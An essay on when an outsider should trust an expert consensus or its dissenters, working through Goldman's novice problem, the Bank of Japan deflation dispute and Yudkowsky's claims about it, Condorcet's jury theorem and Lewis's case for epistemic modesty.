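# Expert Consensus or Expert Dissent: Which to Trust Where Expertise Is Thin, from the Bank of Japan to AI Risk

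## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Most of what people believe about medicine, money or the climate comes from specialists, and specialists disagree. Often a large group holds one view, and a few people with much the same training, working outside that group's hierarchy, reject it. Those few may have retired, live on private donations, or teach in another country. An outsider who wants to know which side is right can follow the technical arguments only in part, but can find out something about who the specialists are and what they stand to gain. The outsider must then decide how far to believe each side.

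In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) calls the outsider's position the novice's problem and compares it with a juror's. A juror who did not see the crime and hears two witnesses contradict each other can still learn which of them was at the scene and which has bad eyesight. A physicist judging another physicist has an easier time, because the physicist can start from physics, while an outsider has to start from other evidence.

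All of this applies only to disputes about facts. An economist may know which policy would raise national income the most, but Worsnip points out in *Deference to Experts* that economists have no special standing on whether national income is what policy should raise.

### The argument for the few

One line of reasoning favours the small group:

1. Specialists who depend on senior colleagues for jobs, publication and promotion have reasons to agree with them that have nothing to do with the truth.
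2. Specialists without such ties lack those reasons.
3. So, head for head, the judgment of specialists without such ties is better evidence.

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast used a model of a firm to show how pressure to agree can arise without anybody wanting it. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model in plain words. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best setting for a machine. An employee can investigate, and working harder makes the result more accurate. The boss wants to reward hard work but has only a rougher estimate of the number. If the true number never comes to light, the boss can only grade the employee's report against that rough estimate, and so has to pay more for reports that land close to it. The employee then does better by shading the report towards whatever the boss probably thinks.

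It matters a good deal that nobody learns the true number. If the machine's output revealed the right setting within a week, the boss could pay for accuracy, and the employee would gain much less from guessing what the boss thinks. The argument for trusting dissenters is therefore strongest in fields where answers come late or never. In those fields, we may also doubt that anyone, including the dissenters, knows much.

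Prendergast's result is theoretical and concerns firms rather than university departments, but it extends easily from a boss to a hiring committee or a journal's referees. *Hierarchy in economics and its implications* makes a similar case about economics. It argues that power and status among economists are so unequally distributed that they create bad incentives for the pursuit of knowledge; five journals, for example, have outsized influence over who gets ahead. We would need empirical evidence to know how much honest dissent such incentives suppress, because neither a model nor the existence of a hierarchy can establish that.

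Financial dependence, at least, does seem to affect what experts conclude. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may not be due to bias, since companies may have mainly funded studies of drugs that already looked promising. But a reader who knew only who sponsored each report would still have been right to read the two sets differently.

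The conclusion about better evidence follows from the two premises only if the two specialists also know about equally much. A coin flip is free of professional pressure, but it provides no evidence about monetary policy. The ties that expose a specialist to pressure may also bring data, seminars and colleagues who catch mistakes, so the tied specialist could be the more accurate of the two despite the pressure.

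Someone without a boss can still have motives other than finding the truth. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism*, an essay by a disillusioned reader of dissenting bloggers, argues that blogging rewards contrarianism. The writer reports that the contrarian case repeatedly failed on a closer look at the full debate. That is only one reader's experience, but the incentive is plausible, since few people subscribe to a newsletter to read that the standard view is right. The premise about specialists without ties is true as it stands, because it rules out only one kind of bad reason.

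"Head for head" also limits the question, because it compares one person with another, while an outsider may have to weigh two hundred people against five.

### Three contests that people confuse

The argument compares specialists with other specialists, so it gives no support to an amateur who takes on the experts alone. Suppose someone finishes an introductory economics course convinced that supply and demand refute the minimum wage. Economists have all taken that course and are still divided over the minimum wage. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) argues that this is most likely because they know further things the student does not. Amateur criticism is also often second-hand. *Learning to love scientific consensus* records the impression that economists themselves invented most of the popular complaints about economics, used them against an older generation, and largely won.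 An amateur who repeats these complaints today may be criticising views that most economists have already abandoned.

The outsider's task is different when an expert dissents from the consensus of their own field, because the outsider only has to choose a side. The AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky did this when he sided with a group of economists who thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky (2017) compares working out a better policy oneself to winning a fifty-kilometre race, and finding people who have already worked one out to the much easier task of picking the likely winner from four runners. He grants that many people who look for a good dissenter end up choosing a faith healer.

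The comparison makes the choice look easier than it is. People who bet on runners can look up their times, but an outsider to monetary policy often has no such clear evidence. The economist Robin Hanson raises a related objection in *Why Be Contrarian?* (2017). He accepts that many institutions are broken and that their official advice is often poor, but argues that this gives readers no reason to expect to pick the right side when experts disagree. To do that, he argues, readers would have to be better than those experts at noticing who is reasoning badly, and most people who think they have this ability are presumably wrong.

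The remaining contest is between professions. In an example from Lewis, someone in the early 1940s asks whether a bomb thousands of times stronger than any existing one is on the way. Specialists in explosives would generally have said no. The physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes, and they were right, although the question sounded like one for the explosives specialists. Pressure from senior colleagues has little to do with such a case, because neither group was rebelling against its own elders. The outsider needed to know whose knowledge bore on the question. Opinion on AI risk, meaning the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, partly resembles this case, since the people who build AI systems and the people who study their long-term effects are largely different groups.

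Real disputes shift from one kind of contest to another. A distinguished physicist who attacks the standard advice on diet looks like a dissenting expert but is closer to a well-read amateur. Worsnip uses the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's phrase "epistemic trespassing" for what experts do when they claim authority outside their own field.

### The terms

An *expert* is someone who answers the question at hand measurably better than an informed layperson, whatever their title. A mechanic is an expert if their diagnoses are right more often than the guesses of a car owner who has read the manual. A *credentialed specialist* is someone with the training or post that usually marks an expert, whether or not they are more accurate. For example, a licensed financial adviser is a credentialed specialist even if their picks do no better than a careful saver's.

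Ordinary speech uses "expert" both for someone with the public status of an expert and for someone with a reliable record, which causes much confusion. As Worsnip puts the dilemma, people with the status are easy to find but may not deserve trust, while people with the record deserve trust but are hard to find, because checking the record seems to require already knowing the answers. Goldman partly solves this by pointing out that some answers become public with time. Hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given afternoon in 2130, but everyone outside there that afternoon will know, and will be able to see who had predicted it.

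Expertise is *thin* in a field where data are scarce, feedback is slow or absent, and predictions are often wrong, so that specialists may be little better than informed laypeople. A careers adviser who tells fifteen-year-olds what work will suit them at fifty is in this position, and seldom learns whether the advice was right. Macroeconomics may be a more consequential example. In *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), Yudkowsky reports that a friend objected to his views on Japan on the grounds that macroeconomic data sets tend to be thin and the field's predictions poor. That objection counts against the central bank's economists as well as their critics.

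A *consensus* is the view of a large majority of a named group of specialists. If nine out of ten dentists in a town recommend the same toothbrush, that is a consensus only of the town's dentists. When the group is left unnamed, the choice of group can decide a dispute without readers noticing. In *Is my view contrarian?*, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser found that whether atheism is a minority view depends on whom one asks. He cites a survey in which about 73% of philosophers were atheists. Scholars who specialise in arguments about God are probably mostly believers, and most of them believed before they met the arguments, because people without faith rarely choose that career. One can also dissent from one group by agreeing with another. Econlib's *How confident should you be* is by an economist who became a contrarian among economists by trusting the collective judgment of markets, even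 to the point of denying that American housing was in a bubble in 2006.

Two judgments are *independent* if, once you know the truth, learning one doesn't help you predict the other. Two friends tell you that a film starts at eight. The second report adds something to the first if each friend rang the cinema separately, but not if both read the same old poster, because any error on the poster would appear in both reports. This is so even if the friends never spoke to each other. Independent judgments can still agree, and good ones usually do.

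Independence in this sense means that dissenters are independent of one another as well as of senior colleagues. Five dissenters who owe nothing to any department head may still have taken their view from the same blog, in which case they count as closer to one dissenter than five. Goldman concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent *of one another*. The numbered argument covers only dissenters' independence from the people above them.

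A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks rain is a bit more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 that it will rain. An outsider can therefore give the majority's view 0.8 and the dissenters' 0.2, or stay near the middle when the specialists are deeply divided. A person can also have two credences in the same claim. An *impression* is what the arguments suggest to you alone, and an *all-things-considered view* is what you believe after allowing for what others think. Lewis gives the example of someone who puts a claim at 0.8 on their own reading of the evidence but settles on 0.6 after taking into account the views of equally able people.

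*Deference* means adopting another person's credence instead of relying on your own reading of the arguments. A walker who sees a clear sky but packs for a 70% chance of rain because that is the forecast has deferred. Worsnip reports that some philosophers think laypeople should defer completely wherever experts can be identified, because giving any weight to their own assessment is more likely to add error than to remove it. Others object that even experts sometimes say absurd things, and that a listener should be able to notice. In practice, people defer very little. *I know best* (2024) asked a representative sample of people to predict unemployment and inflation, with money at stake. Very few accepted a later offer to switch their answers if most experts had chosen the opposite.

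### Two rival answers

The question, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson frames it, is when, if ever, it is rational to act as though you know better than the leading experts (Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). It has two competing general answers.

*Epistemic modesty* is the view that a person's credence should follow the balance of opinion among peers and experts, with the person's own impression counted as one opinion among them. In the strong form that Lewis defends, an outsider who finds the dissenters persuasive should shift toward their view no more than if they had persuaded a stranger of equal ability.

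The *inadequacy argument* is the view that an institution's judgment deserves trust only to the extent that its incentives reward being right and let others correct its errors. Yudkowsky contrasts share prices with a central bank's decisions. Anyone who spots a mistake in a share price can profit from correcting it, but a central bank's governors earn no bonus for being right, and no outsider can overrule them.

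Whether an outsider does better to trust the consensus or the dissenters in a given dispute depends on three things. The first is how independent the opinions are. Two hundred specialists who took their view from one professor provide little more evidence than the professor alone, but two hundred who reached the same view separately provide strong evidence. The second is how good the field is. Where specialists get frequent, quick feedback on their mistakes, a large majority of them is likely to be right. Without that feedback, both the majority and the dissenters have a weaker claim to knowledge. The third is whether the outsider can recognise a good dissenter. Some dissenter may well be right, but that does not help a reader who cannot tell that one from a dozen cranks.

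## What does the Bank of Japan case show?

Japan had *deflation*, a fall in the general level of prices, in most years between 1998 and 2012. Wages and company revenues tend to fall along with prices, but debts do not, so a shopkeeper who borrowed ten million yen still owes ten million after the shop's takings have shrunk. Customers who expect lower prices next year also have some reason to put off buying.

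A central bank usually fights falling prices by cutting the short-term interest rate, so that people borrow and spend more. Borrowing decisions depend on the *real* interest rate, which is the stated rate minus expected inflation. A 3% loan has a real rate of 1% if prices are expected to rise by 2% a year, and so does a 0% loan if prices are expected to fall by 1%. The stated rate cannot go far below zero, because savers would rather hold banknotes than pay a bank to keep their money. Economists call this floor the *zero lower bound*. Once the stated rate reaches it, any further expected deflation raises the real rate, and the central bank can no longer offset the rise with a cut.

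The central bank can still buy government bonds on a large scale, which economists call quantitative easing. It pays with money it creates, mostly in the form of deposits commercial banks hold with it. Those deposits and the cash in circulation make up the *monetary base*. Large purchases push bond prices up and long-term interest rates down. A large part of the dispute was about whether they would do much more than that in Japan.

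Koichi Hamada and Asahi Noguchi (2005), two economists who had publicly criticised the Bank, tell the early history in *The Role of Preconceived Ideas in Macroeconomic Policy*. The Bank raised its overnight rate from 3% in 1989 to 8% in early 1991 to halt a boom in asset prices. It then cut the rate, in their view far too slowly, to 0.4% by the end of 1995. Unemployment rose from 2% in 1990 to 5.4% in 2003. The Bank took its rate to zero in February 1999 and raised it again in August 2000, although prices were still falling. It bought bonds on a large scale from 2001 and reversed that policy in 2006, when the economy seemed to be recovering.

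### The critics and the Bank's reasons

In early 1998 the American economist Paul Krugman wrote down a small model to reassure himself that Japan was in trouble only because its central bank was not trying hard enough. Krugman (2018) recalls in *It's Baaack, Twenty Years Later* that the model led him to a different conclusion. It has two periods, the present and everything after it. Suppose that full employment today requires a real interest rate of minus 2%. With the stated rate stuck at zero, the real rate can fall that far only if people expect 2% inflation. New money does not create that expectation if everyone thinks the central bank will withdraw it when the slump ends, because future prices depend on how much money there is in the future. The new money then sits idle in the banks. Only an increase that the public believes to be permanent raises expected inflation and so lowers the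 real rate. In *It's Baaack*, Krugman (1998) therefore gave the Bank of Japan the now-famous advice to "credibly promise to be irresponsible".

Ben Bernanke, then a professor at Princeton and later head of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, thought the matter simpler. In the title of his 2000 paper, he asked whether Japanese monetary policy was a case of "self-induced paralysis". He argued that issuing money must eventually raise prices, even with interest rates at zero. Otherwise a government could buy as much as it liked with new money and never cause inflation, which is absurd. Kenneth Rogoff, commenting on Krugman's 1998 paper, was just as confident that a 25% increase in the money supply, spent on government debt, would raise expected inflation. The Swedish economist Lars Svensson proposed what he called a foolproof way out. The Bank would announce a rising path for the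 price level, push the yen down, and hold it there until prices caught up. The Bank's own research journal published Svensson's paper in 2001, so the Bank almost certainly knew about it.

The American economist Scott Sumner made the case to a wider public on his blog. In *Who is impersonating Robert Hall?*, Sumner (2013) asked why the Bank could not simply push down the yen. He added that no central bank issuing its own paper money had ever tried to create inflation and failed.

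All of these critics thought the Bank should do more, but they disagreed about how money works at the zero bound. Bernanke and Rogoff thought enough purchases would raise prices, while Krugman thought purchases alone would do almost nothing. The Federal Reserve came close to testing this after 2008, when it expanded the American monetary base far more than anyone had first contemplated. Inflation stayed low, as Krugman had predicted. An outsider who trusted "the critics" in 2000 was trusting at least two incompatible theories, one of which did badly when it was later tested.

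The Bank's officials had reasons for holding back. They regarded a zero interest rate as abnormal, and Hamada and Noguchi suspect that they feared losing the interest rate as a tool more than they feared deflation. Economists who shared their caution argued that banks burdened with bad loans would not pass new money on to borrowers. In 2000 the newspaper *Asahi* warned that a central bank that helps the government sell its bonds makes it easier for politicians to borrow, and that cheap credit lets failing companies put off reform. The Bank had gained legal independence only in 1998, and it had that independence to protect when politicians demanded that it create more money. Masaaki Shirakawa, governor from 2008 to 2013, blamed much of the weak growth on an ageing and shrinking workforce, which no central bank can reverse.

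Some outside economists also doubted the remedy. *Krugman on the Liquidity Trap* (2000), a paper from the Levy Institute in New York State, argued that a policy of credible inflation would neither end the trap nor bring recovery. In Krugman's own model, purchases that the public expects to be temporary achieve nothing, which partly excuses the Bank. But the Bank had done much to create that expectation by raising rates in 2000 and withdrawing the money in 2006.

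### Why an error could last

Yudkowsky followed the dispute through economists' blogs, Sumner's among them, and concluded that Japanese monetary policy was "utterly deranged". His reply to the friend who doubted that he could know this, in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, is the inadequacy argument. In full, it runs:

1. Errors disappear quickly where many well-informed people can profit by correcting them and where their trades themselves make the correction. The prices of large companies' shares, relative to one another, come close to this.
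2. A single committee controls Japan's money supply. Nobody outside it can change the policy by acting on better information.
3. The committee's members receive no bonus when the economy does better, so they gain little money from being right.
4. An outsider who sees the mistake cannot make money from it either. Investors already know that the policy will hold Japanese companies back, and share prices already reflect this.
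5. A very costly mistake can therefore last for years without anyone passing up an easy profit.

The argument shows only that a lasting error is possible. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that he would not have been surprised to find the Bank competent, nor much surprised to find it incompetent. The incentives remove one reason to assume that the Bank must be right, but the belief that it was wrong needs other grounds. Yudkowsky relied on bloggers whose earlier predictions he had seen come true, and on reasoning that seemed sound as far as he could follow it.

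If investors have allowed for bad policy, shares should rise on news that the policy will improve, though Yudkowsky does not pursue this consequence. An outsider can check it without holding any view on monetary theory, and the investors have money at stake. Sumner's post *Liquidity trap?* (January 2013) argues that the reaction of shares and the yen to mere hints of easing was a problem for anyone who thought monetary policy powerless once interest rates reach zero. This is decent evidence that the Bank could still move markets, but weaker evidence that ordinary Japanese people would be better off, because a cheaper yen raises the value in yen of exporters' foreign earnings even if they produce nothing more.

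The point about bonuses is weaker than it looks, because officials want more than money. A governor who ended deflation would have been famous, and Yudkowsky says the government was pressing the Bank to try. A reader commenting on the chapter asked why officials with no stake either way did not give in. Someone replied that the officials may have valued the esteem of colleagues or friends with bad views of monetary policy. Few people would give up a fortune to look good at dinner parties, this person argued, but many would give up looking good to one group to look good to another.

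That would make the Bank an example of the pressure to conform that supports the argument for dissenters. The fullest study of the Bank's resistance, *Taming Japan's Deflation* (2018) by the political scientists Gene Park, Saori Katada, Giacomo Chiozza and Yoshiko Kojo, partly supports this suggestion. They trace the resistance to entrenched ideas hostile to activist monetary policy, and argue that these ideas stayed dominant because the network of people around the Bank was closed to those who thought otherwise. On their account, colleagues mattered a great deal, but mainly by shaping what officials believed. Hamada and Noguchi also blame mistaken ideas more than interests, but they took part in the dispute, so they are not neutral judges of who was mistaken.

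Two further facts suggest that officials were mostly sincere. Nobuyuki Nakahara, a member of the policy board, openly argued for aggressive easing but never won a majority, so a member could dissent and fail to persuade the others. Shirakawa kept defending his doubts after he left the Bank, when he still had a reputation to protect but depended much less on his colleagues' approval.

Officials also had outside approval. In 2000 the *Mainichi* newspaper called for an immediate end to near-zero rates, and *Asahi* wanted the policy corrected soon. *Yomiuri*, the largest of the three main dailies, wanted an inflation target instead. Until about 2002, journalists commonly praised "good deflation", meaning lower prices caused by competition and efficiency.

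Outsiders cannot easily tell whether members of an institution sincerely believe what they say or want approval, because a closed circle tends to produce both. The difference still matters when deciding whom to trust. If the board's majority privately agreed with the critics, its votes hid evidence that the critics were right. If the majority believed what it said, its agreement was real but worth less as evidence, because its members had learned from one another.

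### An institution against a profession

Yudkowsky's choice looks daring if one compares him only with the Bank, but much less so next to a vote of American economists. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school regularly polls a panel of prominent economists from leading American universities. In its *Japan's Deflation* poll, the panel voted on the statement that different policies by the Bank could have avoided the persistent deflation since 1997. They voted no later than 3 February 2013, when readers were already commenting on Sumner's post about the poll, and so before the Bank began its new programme in April.

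| Answer | Economists |
|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 8 |
| Agree | 12 |
| Uncertain | 6 |
| Disagree | 1 |
| No opinion | 7 |
| Did not answer | 4 |

So 20 of the 38 agreed, or 20 of the 27 who took a position or said they were uncertain. Panel members also rated their own confidence. Those who strongly agreed were the more confident supporters, averaging a little over 8, with several at 10, while those who merely agreed averaged 4.5. Robert Hall of Stanford, the only one who disagreed, argued that central banks lose control of prices at the zero bound, when bank reserves become close substitutes for government debt.

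Sumner was glad that only one of 38 economists thought the Bank blameless. He read too much into the vote, since 17 others declined to blame it. The statement was also only about whether the Bank could have prevented deflation. Darrell Duffie of Stanford strongly agreed, commenting that extreme enough policies could have created inflation. But he answered "Perhaps" to what he called the real question, which was whether this would have helped much.

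Opinion was more divided in Japan than on this American panel. Hamada and Noguchi report that most academic economists there thought deflation was harmful but disagreed seriously over what the Bank could do about it. Some wanted an inflation target or a weaker yen, and others saw no room left for monetary policy.

The case therefore sets an institution against much of a profession, rather than a few dissenters against a consensus. Someone who deferred to the Chicago panel would have agreed with Yudkowsky, and Sumner himself advises governments to implement the consensus. Yudkowsky concedes much of this. While writing the chapter, he found that Nobel laureates had also criticised the Bank, and he imagines a defender of modesty replying that this is how reasonable dissent normally works. He answers that the Bank still got it wrong, despite its eminent critics. That is a fair point against trusting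 an institution merely because experts run it, but it doesn't support trusting five specialists over two hundred.

### The experiment of 2013

Shinzo Abe campaigned in late 2012 on a promise of looser money and became prime minister that December. On 22 January 2013 the Bank adopted a 2% inflation target alongside a joint statement with the government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Monthly Economic Report* (2013). Haruhiko Kuroda took over as governor in March. In April the Bank set out to double its balance sheet within about two years, mainly by buying bonds. *The low inflation policy trap* (2014), a post on an economist's blog, notes that inflation rose by about two percentage points as the programme got under way, while it was falling in the other countries the post examined.

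Yudkowsky wrote that Japan immediately had real growth of 2.3%, whereas real GDP (a country's output adjusted for price changes) had previously been trending down. He took this as proof that the economy had been running that far below capacity for lack of money.

In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett found no falling trend in official real GDP data before 2013, apart from the drop in the global recession. Output grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and he could see no clear change in the trend after Kuroda arrived. Unemployment fell, but without an obvious break from its earlier path. Japan had no substantial, sustained inflation until 2022, despite the 2% target. Barnett objected that one of the book's two main examples of knowing better than the experts rested on a mistake. He did not defend the old policy, and said he had no strong disagreement with Sumner's general views.

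Barnett was right about the trend. In *Abenomics*, an early evaluation of Abe's programme, Hausman and Wieland put average real growth from 1993 to 2012 at 0.8% a year, so output was growing, though slowly. Yudkowsky may have confused real GDP with nominal GDP, which measures output at current prices and shrinks when prices fall fast enough. Sumner complained in *Japan and the lunatics* that Japan's nominal GDP in 2013 was far lower than twenty years earlier.

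Sumner replied to Barnett that the policy had helped but that "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive. He said Japanese share prices had responded as though growth would improve, and unemployment had fallen well below its level in the small boom of 2006. Growth had also held up better after the 2014 sales tax rise than after the 1990s one. And because the working-age population was growing more slowly or shrinking, steady growth was better than it looked. Barnett accepted that the easing might have had a modest positive effect for several years, but he still thought that correcting a mistake worth trillions should have had a more visible effect.

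Much of their disagreement goes away once one separates four claims: that policy was too tight, that this cost trillions, that events after 2013 proved it, and that an outsider could have known.

### Was policy too tight?

This claim is probably true, and it is the best supported of the four. Hausman and Wieland estimated that the whole programme added between 0.9 and 1.7 percentage points to growth in 2013, with monetary policy responsible for up to one point. Krugman, who thinks about money quite differently from Sumner, also judged in 2018 that the Bank's policy under Kuroda had had a considerable effect, based on nominal GDP and the fall of the yen. The Bank's December 2024 review of a quarter-century of its policy concluded that the large-scale easing had raised output and prices, though by less than the Bank had first expected. The Bank had an interest in finding that its own work had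 helped, but by 2024 it had no particular reason to flatter the critics of its former leaders.

The case is stronger for the early 1990s than for the years after 1995. Hamada and Noguchi cite a study in which Federal Reserve economists identify 1993 and 1994 as perhaps the crucial period. Inflation was still above zero then, so a sharp rate cut could have taken the real interest rate very low or even below zero. The Bank needed no new theory to do this. How much the Bank could have achieved after 1995 is less clear, because it had almost no room left to cut rates.

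### Did it cost trillions?

Japan's GDP was very roughly $5 trillion a year in this period. If tight money reduced output over the fifteen years from 1998 to 2012, a total loss of $2 trillion would mean losing about $133 billion a year, or 2.7% of GDP. That is possible in a country where unemployment had more than doubled. If the policy kept output only 1% too low, the total would be $750 billion. Hausman and Wieland's estimate of up to one percentage point in the first year fits the smaller figure better, although they thought output remained far below its potential even after the easing.

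Economic theory also limits how large the figure can be. Most economists hold that money has no effect on output in the long run, as Sumner reminded Barnett. Wages and prices eventually adjust, and output then depends on workers, machines and technology. Tight money can cause losses each year only until that adjustment is complete, and the losses do not compound as they would if the country had stopped innovating. Hamada likewise told a Tokyo Foundation meeting in December 2012 that monetary policy should address deflation and the strong yen but could do nothing about structural problems.

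How long the adjustment takes is disputed. The usual account is that employers find it hard to cut wages, so falling prices make labour too expensive and people lose their jobs. *What's more scary ebola or deflation* (2014), another post on the blog that discussed Japan's inflation, questions whether this does much harm when deflation persists, because managers can point to falling prices and most workers would rather take a lower nominal wage than lose their job. But Japanese unemployment climbed for over a decade, which is hard to reconcile with wages that adjusted smoothly. A cost in the trillions is therefore conceivable, though nobody in this exchange produced an estimate that high.

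### Did events prove it?

Yudkowsky's case is weakest here. The policy failed by the Bank's own standard for nine years. Gertler (2017), in *Rethinking the Power of Forward Guidance*, writes that it had "only very limited success" in raising inflation, and that one could no longer blame Japan's stagnation on monetary mismanagement. Mark Gertler was an outside adviser to the Bank, but the problem he describes is awkward for everybody. In the standard model, a credible rise of one percentage point in the inflation target raises inflation by one point almost at once. In Japan, forecasters' long-run expectations were about 1% in early 2013 and rose slowly as actual inflation rose, then fell after a recession and cheaper commodities pulled inflation down. Gertler's explanation is that people who have never seen a central bank hit its target won't believe it will until it does.

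The critics can reply that the Bank still did too little, or did too little to convince people. Fujiwara, Nakazono and Ueda found from survey forecasts that perceptions of the Bank's policy did not change abruptly enough from late 2012 to count as a change of regime. Hausman and Wieland also thought the new policy not yet fully credible. This reply may well be right, but if the programme was too timid to test the critics' theory, it cannot have confirmed it either. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the confidence expressed in 2013. Sumner had written that no such central bank had ever tried to inflate and failed, but the Bank then tried harder than any of its predecessors and missed its target year after year. In *Learning from Japan* (2015), the economists' blog Money and Banking was already drawing the lesson that deflation is hard to end.

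Krugman changed his mind about part of the theory. In 1998 he had assumed that Japan would one day return to normal, meaning that the *natural rate* of interest, the real rate at which the economy has full employment, would become positive again. A later piece, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, considers what happens if it never does. The central bank would then never regain its ordinary powers, and even a credible promise to be irresponsible might have no effect.

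Inflation passed 2% in the spring of 2022, when import prices for energy and food were rising across the world and the yen was falling. It stayed at or above the target through 2025. The Bank ended its negative interest rate in March 2024 and had raised the rate to 0.75% by December 2025. This does not settle the argument, because the rise in inflation came largely from abroad. Growth did not surge when inflation rose, but unemployment was by then only about 2.5%, so there were few idle workers whom extra spending could put back to work.

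### Could an outsider have known?

An outsider could have known by early 2013 which way expert opinion leaned, and could have found the main arguments much earlier. Knowing that the critics were right was harder. *Tokyo should be more wary of remarks by fickle economists* (The Japan Times, April 2002) described some economists urging the Bank to do everything possible to create inflation, others warning that this could wreck the economy, and some changing their minds, apparently to get attention. Even in early 2013, 62% of the 782 readers who answered a poll by the CFA Institute (2013), a body for investment professionals, did not believe that Abe's programme could end the stagnation. They were answering a harder question than the Chicago panel was, and on the evidence so far their pessimism was not foolish.

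Japan's long stay at zero interest rates is hard to explain even in hindsight. *Understanding Persistent ZLB* (Cuba-Borda and Singh, 2023) compares two explanations. One is a trap of expectations, in which people expect deflation and thereby bring it about, and the other is *secular stagnation*, in which the natural rate of interest is permanently negative. The two can call for opposite policies. In the paper's model, inflation and growth tend to rise and fall together under secular stagnation, while a trap of expectations allows them to move in opposite directions. They moved in opposite directions in Japan from 1998 to 2019, which favours the trap of expectations. But even a specialist with a full statistical model would have been very unsure which explanation was right from the data available at the time, especially in the first decade, so a reader of blogs could not have told them apart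 either.

Such a reader could reasonably have been perhaps 80% confident that Japanese money was too tight. Much less evidence supported great confidence about how much this hurt the economy, or how easily the Bank could fix it. Yudkowsky had both kinds of confidence. He trusted Sumner, a blogger whose main conclusion has held up fairly well, but misjudged what evidence would support it. Sumner's theory is mainly about nominal GDP, which did grow faster after 2013, but Yudkowsky pointed to real GDP and got its earlier trend wrong.

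Yudkowsky also calls the example cherry-picked. In the same chapter, he says that he once endorsed the science writer Gary Taubes's theories about the causes of obesity and later came to think he had been badly wrong. He grants that a defender of modesty would call the 2013 test unfair, because governments rarely try the policies he prefers, and when they do, they choose from the most mainstream ones. A commenter on the chapter concluded that a good record on the policies governments do try may reveal little about the rest.

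## Why is the majority of experts usually the safer guide?

The majority of the Chicago panel was a good guide on the Bank of Japan. A theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785 helps explain why following a majority so often works.

### Condorcet's theorem

Take a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Several judges vote on it. Each has the same chance of being right, and their votes are independent. If there are three judges and each is right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, which is more often than any of its members. For any odd number of judges *n*, each right with probability *p*, the same sum is

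$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

where each term is the chance that exactly *k* judges are right. The advantage grows quickly with numbers:

| Judges | Majority right, if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

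The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the judges to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more tosses there are, the more likely it is that most come up right. But if each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and with enough judges an error is almost certain.

Experts who knew nothing would still be right about half the time on a yes-or-no question. They would do worse than chance only if something pushed them towards the wrong answer, such as misleading evidence that they all share. Lewis doubts that professional incentives are often strong enough to do this. A drug company wants favourable results whether or not its drug works, but such results are easier to get when the drug does work. Psychologists published many false findings before their field began to recheck them, but Lewis thinks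 true hypotheses were still more likely to be published than false ones.

The same mathematics shows how accurate a minority must be to outweigh a majority. Suppose both answers looked equally likely beforehand, and each specialist is right 60% of the time whichever answer is true. Each specialist who backs an answer multiplies the odds on it by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Ten who agree make the odds about 58 to 1, and a lone dissenter would have to be right 98% of the time to cancel them out. Now suppose that freedom from senior colleagues raises a specialist's accuracy from 60% to 70%, which would be a large effect. Five such dissenters would balance about ten conforming specialists, but two hundred would far outweigh them.

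These calculations assume full independence, but specialists who share data, methods and teachers are never fully independent. In the more realistic version of the theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, larger groups still do better, but even a very large group is sometimes wrong because shared evidence is sometimes misleading.

When judges differ in skill, the majority can be less reliable than the best judge. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, the majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. The theorem therefore allows for trusting an outstanding dissenter, but an outsider who cannot identify that person is usually better off following the vote.

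### Lewis's case for strong modesty

Condorcet's theorem is about how far an onlooker can trust a vote. Lewis argues that the voters themselves should believe what the onlooker would.

He imagines two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They argue about one tree until each knows all of the other's reasons. Adam still thinks there is a 0.8 probability that it is an oak, and Beatrice thinks the probability is 0.4. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he knows that the two are equally good at identifying them. He has no reason to favour either, so he settles on 0.6.

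Whether or not the tree is an oak, Oliver does better on average than someone who picks Adam or Beatrice at random. We can score each credence by its squared distance from the truth, where 1 means the tree is an oak and 0 means it is not, so lower scores are better. If the tree is an oak, Adam scores 0.04 and Beatrice 0.36, an average of 0.20, while Oliver scores 0.16. If it is not an oak, Adam scores 0.64 and Beatrice 0.16, an average of 0.40, while Oliver scores 0.36. In each case the closer of Adam and Beatrice still beats Oliver, but nobody knows in advance who that will be.

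Adam and Beatrice know everything Oliver knows, including that they are equally good. The leaf shapes persuade Adam but not Beatrice, and neither can see why the other disagrees. From what they know, Adam is as likely as Beatrice to be missing something. Lewis concludes that both should move to 0.6.

Lewis argues that Adam should set aside his own view of the leaves, odd as that seems, because his 0.8 already reflects it. If Adam moves to 0.6 and then edges back up because the leaves still look so convincing, he counts his impression twice and Beatrice's once. That gives an average of about 0.67 (from 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4), and Adam has no good reason for the extra 0.07.

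Lewis admits that taking the midpoint is only approximately right. When people hold different evidence, the right answer can lie outside the range of their opinions. He gives an example from Hal Finney in which two coins land out of sight. You learn that the first is heads, and another person learns that the second is heads. Each of you reports a 50% chance that both are heads. Anyone who had seen tails would have reported zero, so each of you can be certain that both coins are heads.

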